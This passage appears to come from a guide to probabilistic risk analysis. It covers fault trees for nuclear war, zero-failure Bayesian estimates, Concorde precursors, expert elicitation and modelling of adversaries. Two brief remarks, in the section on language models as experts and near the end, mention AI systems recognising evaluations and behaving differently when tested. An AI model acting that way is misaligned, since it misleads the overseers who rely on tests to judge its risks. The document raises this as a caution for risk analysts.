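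Baum and colleagues then collected 60 historical incidents and assigned each to a class. All but one are precursors, meaning events that went part of the way towards a catastrophe and stopped. The exception is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far by their definition.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended first strike** | **34** | |
| Direct war, deliberate escalation | 11 | Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 |
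| Proxy war, deliberate escalation | 9 | Korean War, 1950–51 |
| Crisis, deliberate escalation | 9 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
| Direct war, inadvertent escalation | 2 | Attack on the USS *Liberty*, 1967 |
| Proxy war, inadvertent escalation | 0 | |
| Crisis, inadvertent escalation | 3 | Bear at Duluth, 1962 |
| **Mistaken retaliation** | **26** | |
| Unauthorised explosion | 4 | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
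| Explosion of a weapon built by a non-state group | 4 | Aum Shinrikyo's plan to mine uranium, 1992 |
| Accidental explosion on home soil | 3 | Bomber crash at Goldsboro, 1961 |
| Accidental explosion on foreign soil | 0 | |
| False alarm from a military exercise | 3 | NATO's Able Archer exercise, 1983 |
| False alarm from a non-military event | 7 | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |
| False alarm from human error | 3 | Training tape loaded by mistake, 1979 |
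| False alarm from an equipment fault | 2 | Faulty computer chip, 1980 |

The incidents vary widely in how far they went. Five of the six safety devices on a nuclear bomb failed when the aircraft carrying it broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at Duluth, Minnesota, which triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got no further than buying a ranch in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium.

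Baum and colleagues gave no probability of nuclear war, because they thought any figure would need considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. The main difficulty is judging how close each incident came to nuclear war. They cite Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came close, and Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had.

The estimated risk depends heavily on that dispute. The dataset has 15 false alarms in 73 years, or about one every five years. The rate of nuclear war from false alarms would be roughly 0.02% a year if each had one chance in 1,000 of causing a war, and roughly 1% a year if each had one chance in 20.

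The counts are also incomplete. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the conventional wars and American incidents than of the attempts at nuclear terrorism. They list one plot to steal uranium, in Ukraine in 2015, but note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's database holds at least 714 cases of theft or loss.

They do draw one conclusion from the model without numbers. Eleven of the 14 classes involve a mistake, which they say raises questions about how reliable deterrence is. This is weak evidence, because the number of classes depends on how the analysts divided them. For example, merging accidents at home with accidents abroad would leave ten classes of mistake without changing the risk. The other three classes, which cover deliberate escalation, contain 29 of the 60 incidents.

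### Signs of a badly drawn tree

Vesely and colleagues suggest checking that the inputs to every OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it, not causes of it. "Valve shut by mistake", for example, is a kind of "valve shut". A tree with "false alarm" as an input to an OR gate under "nuclear war" fails this check. A false alarm can cause a nuclear war only if leaders also believe it and decide to launch, so the analyst needs an AND gate there.

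Overlapping branches are harder to spot. Baum and colleagues admit that the fighting in Ukraine from 2013 to 2015 could count as a direct war for Russia and as a crisis or a proxy war for the United States. Five of their 60 incidents come from the Cuban crisis, including the bear, the Soviet submarine and a satellite that American radar operators mistook for a missile. Listing them separately is legitimate if each could have started a war in a different way. But an analyst would be double counting if they gave the whole crisis a 10% chance of war (Hellman's low estimate) and then added separate chances for the bear, the submarine and the satellite.

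A good test for overlap between classes is to ask two people to sort the same incidents separately. They might well disagree about some of the incidents in this dataset. In 1966 a French bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon because of a short circuit in a display screen. The dataset lists this under non-military events, though it looks like an equipment fault. It also counts the crash of an American bomber in Greenland, which is Danish territory, as an accident on home soil, and lists no accidents on foreign soil. These choices would not change a total, but they could lead people to spend money on the wrong remedy.

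A tree's completeness is how far it includes every route to the top event. The false-alarm classes of Baum and colleagues cover exercises, non-military events, human error and equipment faults. A hacker who made a warning system display an attack would not fit any of them. Baum and colleagues say they can add scenarios as people discover them, but their model has no "everything else" branch, so any total calculated from it would leave out the undiscovered ones. Reactor analysts had detailed plans of their plants and still missed routes that later led to accidents, so analysts of war should expect to miss some too.

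Finally, some steps are too vague for any evidence to count for or against them. For example, nobody could tell when "Leaders lose their fear of nuclear war" had happened. "A government moves nuclear weapons out of storage during a war" is far better. According to the dataset, Pakistan did this in 1999, although its army chief at the time, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the country's means of delivering them were not operational. Historians can investigate that disagreement, and their findings could raise or lower the estimate. If an analyst cannot think of any discovery that would change a step's probability, the step needs rewording, or merging with a neighbouring step that people can observe.

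## Finding a probability for each step

The best source for a step's probability is a count of how often the step has happened on the same system, out of a known number of opportunities and under the conditions the tree assumes. A count from a similar system is next best. If the step has never happened, a run of trials without a failure can still put an upper limit on its probability, and accidents that stopped partway can help estimate the probabilities of the early steps. Expert judgement ranks lower, because experts on rare events seldom find out whether their estimates were right. Estimates from language models rank lowest, at least until someone has tested them on questions of this kind.

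### Counting failures

The supersonic airliner Concorde flew for 24 years before its only fatal crash, in July 2000. The French accident report, which Hellman quotes, lists 57 burst or deflated tyres, an average of one for every 1,500 flights. That implies about 85,500 flights.

Luck affects any count, so the rate needs an interval. The usual 95% interval runs from one failure in 1,980 flights, a rate that would give only a 2.5% chance of 57 or more failures, to one in 1,160, which would give only a 2.5% chance of 57 or fewer. These two rates differ by a factor of 1.7. For a single event, such as the Cuban crisis in 50 years of data, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 220.

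The interval accounts only for chance, not for changes in the failure rate. Between 1995 and 2000 Concorde's tyres failed once in 3,000 flights, a rate far outside the interval. An analyst working in early 2000 would have had to choose between a long record that was out of date and a shorter one with fewer failures.

Very small counts can also mislead. In June 1999 a British general at Pristina airport in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the order, since one of the two officers did. This method would give 50% for any disagreement between two people, and with one case out of two, the 95% interval runs from 1% to 99%.

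A count of incidents is of little use without the number of opportunities for one to occur, which incident lists rarely include. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed this problem for AI. Incident databases often omit which AI capabilities were involved, and developers tend to publicise successes more than failures. Benchmark tests are easier to count, but they mostly measure whether a system can do something and provide little information about how often anyone would use it to cause harm.

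### A step that has never failed

Many steps on the way to a catastrophe have never happened on record but could still happen. The standard way to estimate their probabilities is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what they believed about the probability before seeing the record, and then updates it with that evidence.

The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the analyst multiplies by n + 1 to make the total probability one:

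f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

Under this density, the average value of 1 − p is

∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The average value of p is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is also the probability that the next trial fails.

A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Its average after n trials without a failure is 1/(2n + 2). The table compares the two priors for three records from the nuclear age.

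| Record without a failure | n | Uniform prior: average | Uniform prior: 95% upper limit | Jeffreys prior: average | Jeffreys prior: 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm that reached a national leader | 1 | 33% | 78% | 25% | 77% |
| 37 years with the same warning systems | 37 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 66 years of nuclear deterrence | 66 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 0.75% | 2.9% |

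Hellman counts the 66 years from 1955. The other two records come from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), who use n = 1 in their model of nuclear war caused by a false alarm.

The "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials. For the last row, the limit is 3/66, or 4.5%. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that, among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one other agree with the rule.

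The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one of which failed. After one real trial, two of the three trials are imaginary, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. After 66 years without a failure, only two of the 68 trials are imaginary, but the only failure is still one of them. The Jeffreys prior adds one imaginary trial with half a failure, so its estimate for 66 years is about half as large. Both estimates fall as more years pass without a failure, but the Jeffreys estimate remains about half the other.

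A uniform prior also doesn't really express ignorance, because an analyst who claims to start with no opinion can get different answers from the same record by dividing it into trials differently. If the whole 66 years without a nuclear war count as one trial, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of war in the next 66 years. If each year counts as a separate trial, the chance over the same period is 1 − 67/133, or about 50%.

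The two averages for 66 years, 0.75% and 1.5%, lie on either side of Hellman's 1% a year, but they don't support it. The formula would give the same figures for anything that has not happened in 66 years, including the eruption of a volcano that geologists consider extinct.

The prior should include any relevant information the analyst has. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has had a serious reaction. A uniform prior gives a risk of 0.59% for the next patient. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the estimate falls to 0.022%.

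Their argument for using what is known is convincing, but their prior is questionable. They fitted a standard curve to two judgements, and the curve also implies an even chance that the risk is below about one in 700 million. Probably no radiologist would say that about a new drug. An analyst who fits a curve to a few judgements should check what else it implies.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as the estimate to be cautious. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the rate of false alarms put the chance that she had the disorder below 2%, while using the average from a prior based on medical advice put it at 5.3%. The cautious estimate of false alarms therefore made the disorder look less likely. In a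 chain of steps, using upper limits usually makes the final probability too high. If an analyst used 4.4% instead of 1.5% at each of three steps, the product would be about 25 times too high.

### Accidents that stopped short

A step that has never happened is often the last in a chain whose earlier steps have happened many times. Hellman describes the Concorde crash as four steps: a tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway, pieces of the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Before the first crash, in 2000, six of the 57 tyre failures had punctured a tank. These precursors give the second step a probability of 10.5%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21.5%.

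Suppose an analyst had used these counts in early 2000, with a uniform prior for the two steps that had never happened. Six punctures without a fire give a one-in-eight chance of fire. With no fires on record, the chance that a fire would destroy the aircraft is simply the prior's average, one half. The yearly rate does not matter here, only the risk per flight:

6/85,500 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 4.4 crashes per million flights

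The Boeing 737, by comparison, had a rate of at most 1.25 per million, depending on the version. Hellman thinks a risk assessment might well have led to Concorde's grounding before the crash, and this calculation seems to support his view. But the probabilities for two of the four steps, the fire and the crash, depend heavily on the prior. If the chance of fire were 1%, the result would be 0.35 per million, no worse than for many 737s. The precursors were reason enough to study urgently whether leaking fuel would ignite, but they could not by themselves show that the aircraft was unsafe.

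Hellman explains that analysts in such a study could have started with how often fires followed fuel leaks on ordinary airliners and supersonic military aircraft, then adjusted for Concorde's airflow and sources of ignition. He proposes similar substitutes for nuclear war, such as cases where deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed, and war games that ended in nuclear war. These are much looser comparisons, since players in a war game, for example, know that nobody will die.

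The Concorde case also benefits from hindsight, because people remember its burst tyres only because of the crash. To learn how much warning such a record gives, researchers would also have to study aircraft that had many similar incidents and never crashed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this problem by scoring incidents as they occur. It set up its precursor programme in 1979, after a review of the *Reactor Safety Study* recommended one. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, analysts score an event that could start an accident, such as the loss of outside power, by calculating the probability that it would have led to core damage. They score a faulty safeguard by calculating how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

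The invented power plant from the start shows how to calculate the second kind. Its outside supply fails with probability 0.1 a year, its diesel generator with probability 0.05 and its battery with probability 0.2. Suppose the diesel is broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, and nobody notices. The outside supply has a 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02 chance of failing in that time, so the chance of losing all power is normally 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002. With the diesel certain to fail, it is 0.02 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.004. The score is the difference, 0.0038, even if the outside supply never failed during those 73 days.

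The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. Its list for 2024 includes a failed gasket that caused an oil leak in an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York. The plant was exposed to this fault for 195 days. A much more serious case came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. NRC analysts estimated that this increased the probability of core damage by about 0.006, or 6,000 times the threshold.

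No core damage occurred at either plant. The scores rely on a model for all the steps that did not happen, so they are too low if the model omits a route to core damage. Still, calculating them requires analysts to state how close each incident came to disaster, which nobody has done for most of the nuclear-war incidents that Baum and colleagues collected.

### Asking experts

When there are no relevant counts, analysts use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. Lugar's survey gave every answer equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

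The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high.

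Suppose Anna's results are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and Ben's are 6, 4, 4 and 6. Ben's ranges are too narrow, so twelve of the 20 true values fall outside them. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 0.83 for Anna and about one in 700,000 for Ben. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by making every range very wide. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight, so Ben would get none however narrow his ranges were.

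Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights with some of the test questions and checked the combined answers against the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for how narrow the ranges are. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while equal weights scored better on accuracy for the questions held back. That matters for estimates of catastrophe, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the outcome people most need to prepare for.

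These results concern quantities that someone eventually measured. An expert who is good at estimating leak rates or troop numbers may be no better than anyone else at estimating the probability that a president would order a nuclear strike. Cooke's method can still remove people who are badly overconfident in their own field.

Even good experts are sensitive to how an analyst asks the question. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This tendency for answers to shift towards an initial number, even a plainly irrelevant one, is called *anchoring*.

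Hellman's procedure for reaching 1% a year is also open to anchoring, because he asks people whether 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. Someone asked about 1% and 0.001% instead might settle on 0.03%. The National Academies note that this approach shares the usual problems of expert elicitation and that few people have tested it. An analyst can reduce anchoring by collecting each expert's figures before showing them anyone else's, and by asking for the high and low figures before the middle one.

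The form of the answer matters too, especially for small probabilities. People who answer in whole percentages cannot give a value between 0 and 1%, such as one in 200 or one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was a few per cent when people gave percentages, but below one in a million when they gave odds of "one in X" and saw examples of other rare events. The examples may have acted as anchors, so it is unclear which answer is closer to what people believed. It is sensible to ask experts for both forms and discuss any large difference with them.

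### Language models as experts

Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to judge how one affects the other, and eliciting their estimates carefully takes a lot of their time. Some builders of AI risk models have therefore used language models in place of human experts, including for cyberattacks.

The evidence so far is mixed. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that some simulated experts have produced risk estimates that correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But correlation is a weak test here, because it would still be perfect if every probability from a language model were ten times too high. Multiplying three such probabilities would give a result 1,000 times too high.

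Jackson and colleagues also review several more detailed experiments. Capstick and colleagues used language models to write priors for statistical predictions, such as medical classification, and let human experts add their knowledge in ordinary language. Selby and colleagues found that language models could produce informative priors, and that telling a model to answer as an expert helped, but the models were biased towards well-documented subjects and different models gave inconsistent answers. Quarks and colleagues obtained cybersecurity estimates that were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has yet shown that their absolute values are correct.

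A tree needs probabilities that are accurate in absolute size. Cooke's test questions could help to check this, provided that the answers became known only after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model might have memorized them. The analyst should also not treat ten simulated experts as ten independent opinions. If they all run on one model, they share the same training data, which probably includes published estimates such as Hellman's.

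Using a language model to estimate risks from AI is also circular, because the model is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may recognise an evaluation and skew their answers. They recommend using simulated experts alongside human ones, in a structured process. For now, the safest use of a language model is probably to suggest considerations that the human experts have missed, while the experts estimate the probabilities themselves.

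### Recording where each number came from

Multiplying the estimates for each step gives a single number that doesn't show how reliable each estimate is. The figure of 4.4 crashes per million flights, for example, combines good counts with two near-guesses. Keeping a table with a row for every step solves this problem. The table below records the Concorde estimate as it might have stood in early 2000.

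| Step | Estimate | 95% range | Basis | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tyre fails on a flight | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,980 to 1 in 1,160 | Count: 57 in about 85,500 flights | Using only 1995–2000, when the rate was 1 in 3,000 |
| A tank is punctured, given a tyre failure | 10.5% | 4% to 21.5% | Count: 6 of 57 | Different tyres or stronger tanks |
| The fuel catches fire, given a puncture | 12.5% | 0.4% to 41% | No fires in 6 punctures, uniform prior | Data on fuel leaks in other aircraft |
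| The aircraft crashes, given a fire | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | No cases, uniform prior | Data on fires in flight in other aircraft |

The word "given" in the last three rows marks those numbers as conditional probabilities. If a number comes from experts, the table should also include who they were, how the analyst worded the question, how they answered and how much they disagreed. If it comes from a language model, the table should include the model's version and the exact prompt.

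The last column shows when to revise the estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants wanted modellers to track each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, and to update when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. After the crash, Concorde's operators lined the fuel tanks and fitted tougher tyres, so an analyst with this table would have known to stop using the counts in the first two rows.

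## Steps that depend on someone's choice

All four steps in the Concorde table involve something bursting, leaking or burning. Many trees also have steps that depend on what a person does, such as whether an operator restarts a pump or a president orders a nuclear strike.

Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from many pumps doing the same job, and installing a better alarm doesn't change that rate. A leader may face a decision like Kennedy's in the Cuban missile crisis only once, and adding a safeguard may change the leader's reasons for the decision. An operator's slip at a control panel is much more like a pump failure, and reactor engineers have treated it as one.

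### Human error as a failure rate

*Human reliability analysis* estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task. Reactor studies have to include it. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US nuclear regulator, cites a 1985 study that attributed 50% to 70% of the risk at nuclear plants to human error.

The most widely used method has been THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed it, and parts of it appeared in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Swain and Guttmann (1980) then set out the full method in a draft, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Its error rates come from reactor control rooms, bomb factories and chemical plants, and from expert judgement where data were missing.

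The analyst first breaks a task into small actions, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and finds the entry that best fits each action in the handbook's 27 tables. The entry gives a basic error probability and an "error factor" for its uncertainty. For example, a probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 means a range from 0.0002 to 0.005. The analyst then multiplies the probability by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience. The analyst also adjusts for cases where failing at one action makes failing at the next more likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure gives the probability of failing the whole task.

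Kelly and Boring work through an example with SPAR-H, a simplified method that takes its error rates from THERP. A crew has to restore a plant's service water, which cools its equipment. They know what is wrong, but they have barely enough time, they are under high stress and the job is complex. The starting value for carrying out an action is 0.001. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, high stress by 2 and high complexity by 5:

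0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

The crew therefore has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the analyst enters that probability in the fault tree as for any other part. If the crew also had to work out what was wrong, the starting probability of failure for that diagnosis would be 0.01, and the same conditions would raise it to 1. SPAR-H includes a correction for cases where several bad conditions coincide.

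The multipliers are round numbers, so the result is only approximate, but they guard against the common mistake of overestimating human reliability. Kelly and Boring put ordinary human performance at one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts, and exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to 100,000. An error rate of one in a million attempts is therefore unrealistic for a human operator.

### Slips and decisions

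The course sorts errors into four kinds, following the psychologist James Reason. In a slip, someone means to do the right thing and does something else, such as turning the wrong switch. In a lapse, they forget to do it. In a mistake, they act on a wrong understanding of the situation. In a violation, they deliberately break the rules, sometimes with good intentions.

THERP works best for slips and lapses, because the analyst knows the right action in advance, the worker is trying to perform it, and many workers perform it many times, in plants or in simulators. The probability of a mistake is harder to estimate, since it depends on what the worker believes, which varies with the accident.

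A decision to start a nuclear war may not involve the kind of error that human-error tables count. A leader who orders a first strike in a crisis may have read the situation correctly and followed every procedure. The tables' adjustment for stress doesn't carry over either. Stress makes an operator more likely to mishandle a valve, but a frightened leader might be quicker to strike or quicker to compromise, so the analyst can't use a table to decide whether to raise or lower the probability.

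Analysts then usually have only expert judgement to rely on, as Hellman did for his last two steps. It can work reasonably well if the person making the choice is not responding to the safeguards being compared. Judging the probability is harder when an attacker studies those safeguards, and American analysts argued over that case in 2008.

### The bioterrorism dispute

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. The department took its method from reactor safety studies. Its event tree had 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists would attack and which of eight kinds of target they would choose. Later stages covered how they would obtain, produce and transport the agent, and whether the authorities would intercept it. The attacker decides the outcome at 12 of the 17 stages. The department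 gave each of those decisions a probability, as if it were a random equipment failure. It got the probabilities from experts, most of whom worked for one contractor.

A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. It objected that the probability of an attacker's choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input. If scientists discovered that one of the agents was far deadlier than anyone had thought, terrorists would presumably take more interest in it, but its probability in the tree would stay the same. The committee also doubted that experts could supply good probabilities directly, because they would have to work through the attacker's whole decision in their heads. It argued that fixed probabilities were especially unsuitable when terrorists could watch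 what the United States did and respond.

The tree's treatment of repeated attacks shows how far it was from modelling a thinking opponent. It multiplied the deaths from one successful attack by the expected number of attacks before the authorities stopped the group. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9, that number is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and a revised formula gave 91. The committee thought even the right formula would be of little use, because every probability in the tree would change after the first attack.

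In its summary for the National Academies, the committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected it. The department disagreed and responded to a draft of the report with a technical review. The department's attachments include a paper on "alleged" mathematical errors and a poll of risk and decision analysts by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt.

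Ezell and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single method to be enough, and that event trees with probabilities estimated by experts were still useful alongside decision and game models.

They have a point about probability, because if it measures a state of knowledge, as Kaplan and Garrick hold, a defender can put a probability on a choice the attacker has already made. The committee's alternative also needs expert judgement about what the attacker wants and knows. But the probabilities experts give today apply to attackers facing today's defences. The department wanted its ranking to guide spending on new defences, and for that purpose the committee's objection is decisive unless the experts give new probabilities for each defence under consideration.

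### Guarding one of two targets

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two railway stations, and a successful attack on either would kill 100 people. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at station A and 0.6 at station B. Experts think there is a 75% chance that the attacker will choose A and a 25% chance of B. The expected number of deaths is

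0.75 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = 75

The government has one team of guards. It can send them all to station A, which lowers the chance of success there to 0.2, or split them between the two stations, which lowers the chance to 0.4 at each.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the 75% and 25% stay fixed | Expected deaths if the attacker goes where success is likeliest after seeing the guards |
|---|---|---|
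| No guards | 75 | 75 (no guards to respond to) |
| All guards at A | 30 | 60 |
| Guards split | 40 | 40 |

In a tree with fixed probabilities, guarding A appears to save 45 lives. If the attacker sees the guards and moves to B, guarding A saves only 15, so the tree overstates the benefit threefold and ranks the two defences in the wrong order. A tree with rough inputs can often still rank remedies correctly, as the power plant example showed, but here the remedy changes one of the inputs.

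The size of the error depends on how much the attacker notices and how easily they can change plans. If the guards wear plain clothes and the attacker never learns of them, the fixed probabilities are right and guarding A is the better choice. If half of those who would have attacked A switch to B, the expected number of deaths is 45. A fixed tree can also understate the benefit of guards, because some attackers may give up when they see them.

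### Modelling the choice

Analysts can use several methods to model how the choice depends on the defences. Each method replaces the probability of the choice with other inputs, which may be no easier to find.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Decision node in a tree | The opponent's options, aims and beliefs about the odds | The option that best serves those aims |
| Influence diagram | The same, with a table of probabilities for each uncertain factor, given the factors it depends on | The best option and the range of outcomes |
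| Game model | Both sides' options, aims and resources, and what each knows about the other | A choice for each side that allows for the other's |
| War game | Players who know the opponent well, rules, and enough repetitions to see how much the results vary | Moves that the analysts had not thought of |

A *decision node* is a fork where the analyst works out the opponent's best option instead of assigning probabilities to the branches. If all the guards are at A, an attacker who only wants to kill as many people as possible chooses B, because the expected deaths are 60 at B and 20 at A.

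This gives a single answer, but a risk estimate needs a probability. The analyst can get one by treating the attacker's aims as uncertain. Suppose 30% of possible attackers see A as a symbol and value a success there four times as highly as one at B. For them, attacking A is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and attacking B is worth 0.6, so they still attack A. Another 45% would have chosen A before but now switch to B, and the remaining 25% preferred B all along. The probability of an attack on A falls from 75% to 30%, and the expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 48. The 30% is now calculated for this defence, as the committee wanted, but experts still have to judge how many attackers care about symbols and how much.

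*Adversarial risk analysis* models an opponent's choice more fully, using probability distributions for the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning. The 2023 National Academies report on nuclear risk describes it as better suited to a few well-understood opponents, such as North Korea, than to opportunistic terrorists.

Decision nodes can also represent governments' choices. *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use* (Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest, 2018) models two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with Red considering whether to invade one of Blue's allies. Red's moves are decisions, while Blue's are chance events whose probabilities represent Red's beliefs about what Blue will do. Red tries to limit its military casualties, its loss of credibility at home and abroad, and the risk of nuclear escalation. In the model, Red is more likely to use a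 nuclear weapon if its attack stalls. It also becomes more aggressive late in the conflict if Blue has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

The second result would matter to any government considering such a promise, but the evidence for it is weak because the probabilities in the tree came from an interview with one expert. He gave, for example, a 1% chance that Red would expect Blue to use a nuclear weapon after losing the first battle. The model is useful for finding which of these judgements would change Red's decision, and an expert with a different view of Red could test it with other numbers.

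An *influence diagram* presents much the same information as a tree with decision nodes, but as a network with arrows showing which factors depend on which. It is more compact when many factors interact. In 2012 Paté-Cornell and a colleague used two influence diagrams, one for each side, to model the Philippine government's fight against a terrorist group on the island of Mindanao. The two sides chose their moves in turn over three simulated years, and the researchers compared the results with what had happened. According to the National Academies, a similar model of nuclear conflict between countries is possible. There would be no comparable record to check that model against.

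In a game model, both sides choose. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes one with three moves. The defender invests in defences within a budget, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then uses the defences it bought to limit the damage. The analyst looks for the investment that makes the worst attack least harmful. For the two stations, the best choice is to split the guards, because the worst attack then causes 40 expected deaths rather than 60.

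The committee accepts that this is a very conservative way to plan. It assumes that the attacker sees the defences clearly and wants exactly what the defender fears most. If the attacker wants something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts. That is acceptable for choosing defences, but estimating the yearly risk of a catastrophe also requires the probability that someone will attack, which game models of this kind cannot provide. Estimates of nuclear terrorism face the same problem.

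War games need less mathematics than the other methods and more knowledge of the opponent. The committee recommends *red teaming*, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. The players have to know the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs, and they have to be free to choose their own attacks. In TOPOFF 3, then the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise held in the United States, the organisers scripted the attacks in advance, so the exercise tested only the defenders. Red teaming reveals weaknesses but does not show how to divide money among defences. In a risk estimate, it is probably most useful for finding missing branches, because the share of players who choose an attack is a poor guide to how often real attackers would choose it.

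The same problem arises wherever the thing being modelled can notice a safeguard and react to it. If an AI system can recognise a test, it may fail at a different rate when it is not being tested, so an analyst should not use its test failure rate in a tree the way they would use the failure rate of a pump.

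## From step probabilities to yearly rates and dates

The figures for the two railway stations were the expected deaths from one attack. The risk also depends on how often attacks happen, so an estimate must be for a specific period of time.

Perry put the odds of a terrorist nuclear explosion at even over a decade, and Garwin put them at 10% to 20% over a single year. Perry's estimate is equivalent to about 7% a year, which is less than Garwin's lower figure, although even odds sound more worrying. Hellman never uses the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" on its own, because he thinks it makes no sense without a time period.

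### Converting a rate into a probability

An annual rate is the expected number of events a year, so unlike a probability, it can be greater than one. Concorde had 57 tyre failures in 24 years, a rate of about 2.4 a year, while the probability of at least one failure in a year was about 91%. For something that can fail only once, engineers use the *hazard rate*, which Idaho National Laboratory defines in terms of the chance that it fails in the next short interval, given that it has survived so far. The hazard rate also applies to a war that would destroy civilisation, because such a war could happen only once.

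To convert a constant rate λ into a probability over t years, divide the t years into n short intervals. The chance of an event in each interval is about λt/n, so the chance of no event in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). Therefore

P(at least one event in t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of 1% a year over a century, λt is 1 and the probability is 63%. Multiplying the rate by the number of years would give 100%. That shortcut works only when the product is small. At 0.1% a year over a century, it gives 10% instead of 9.5%.

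To go the other way, from a probability P to a rate, use

λ = −ln(1 − P)/t

Perry's 50% in ten years becomes 0.069, or 6.9% a year. Dividing 50% by ten would give only 5%.

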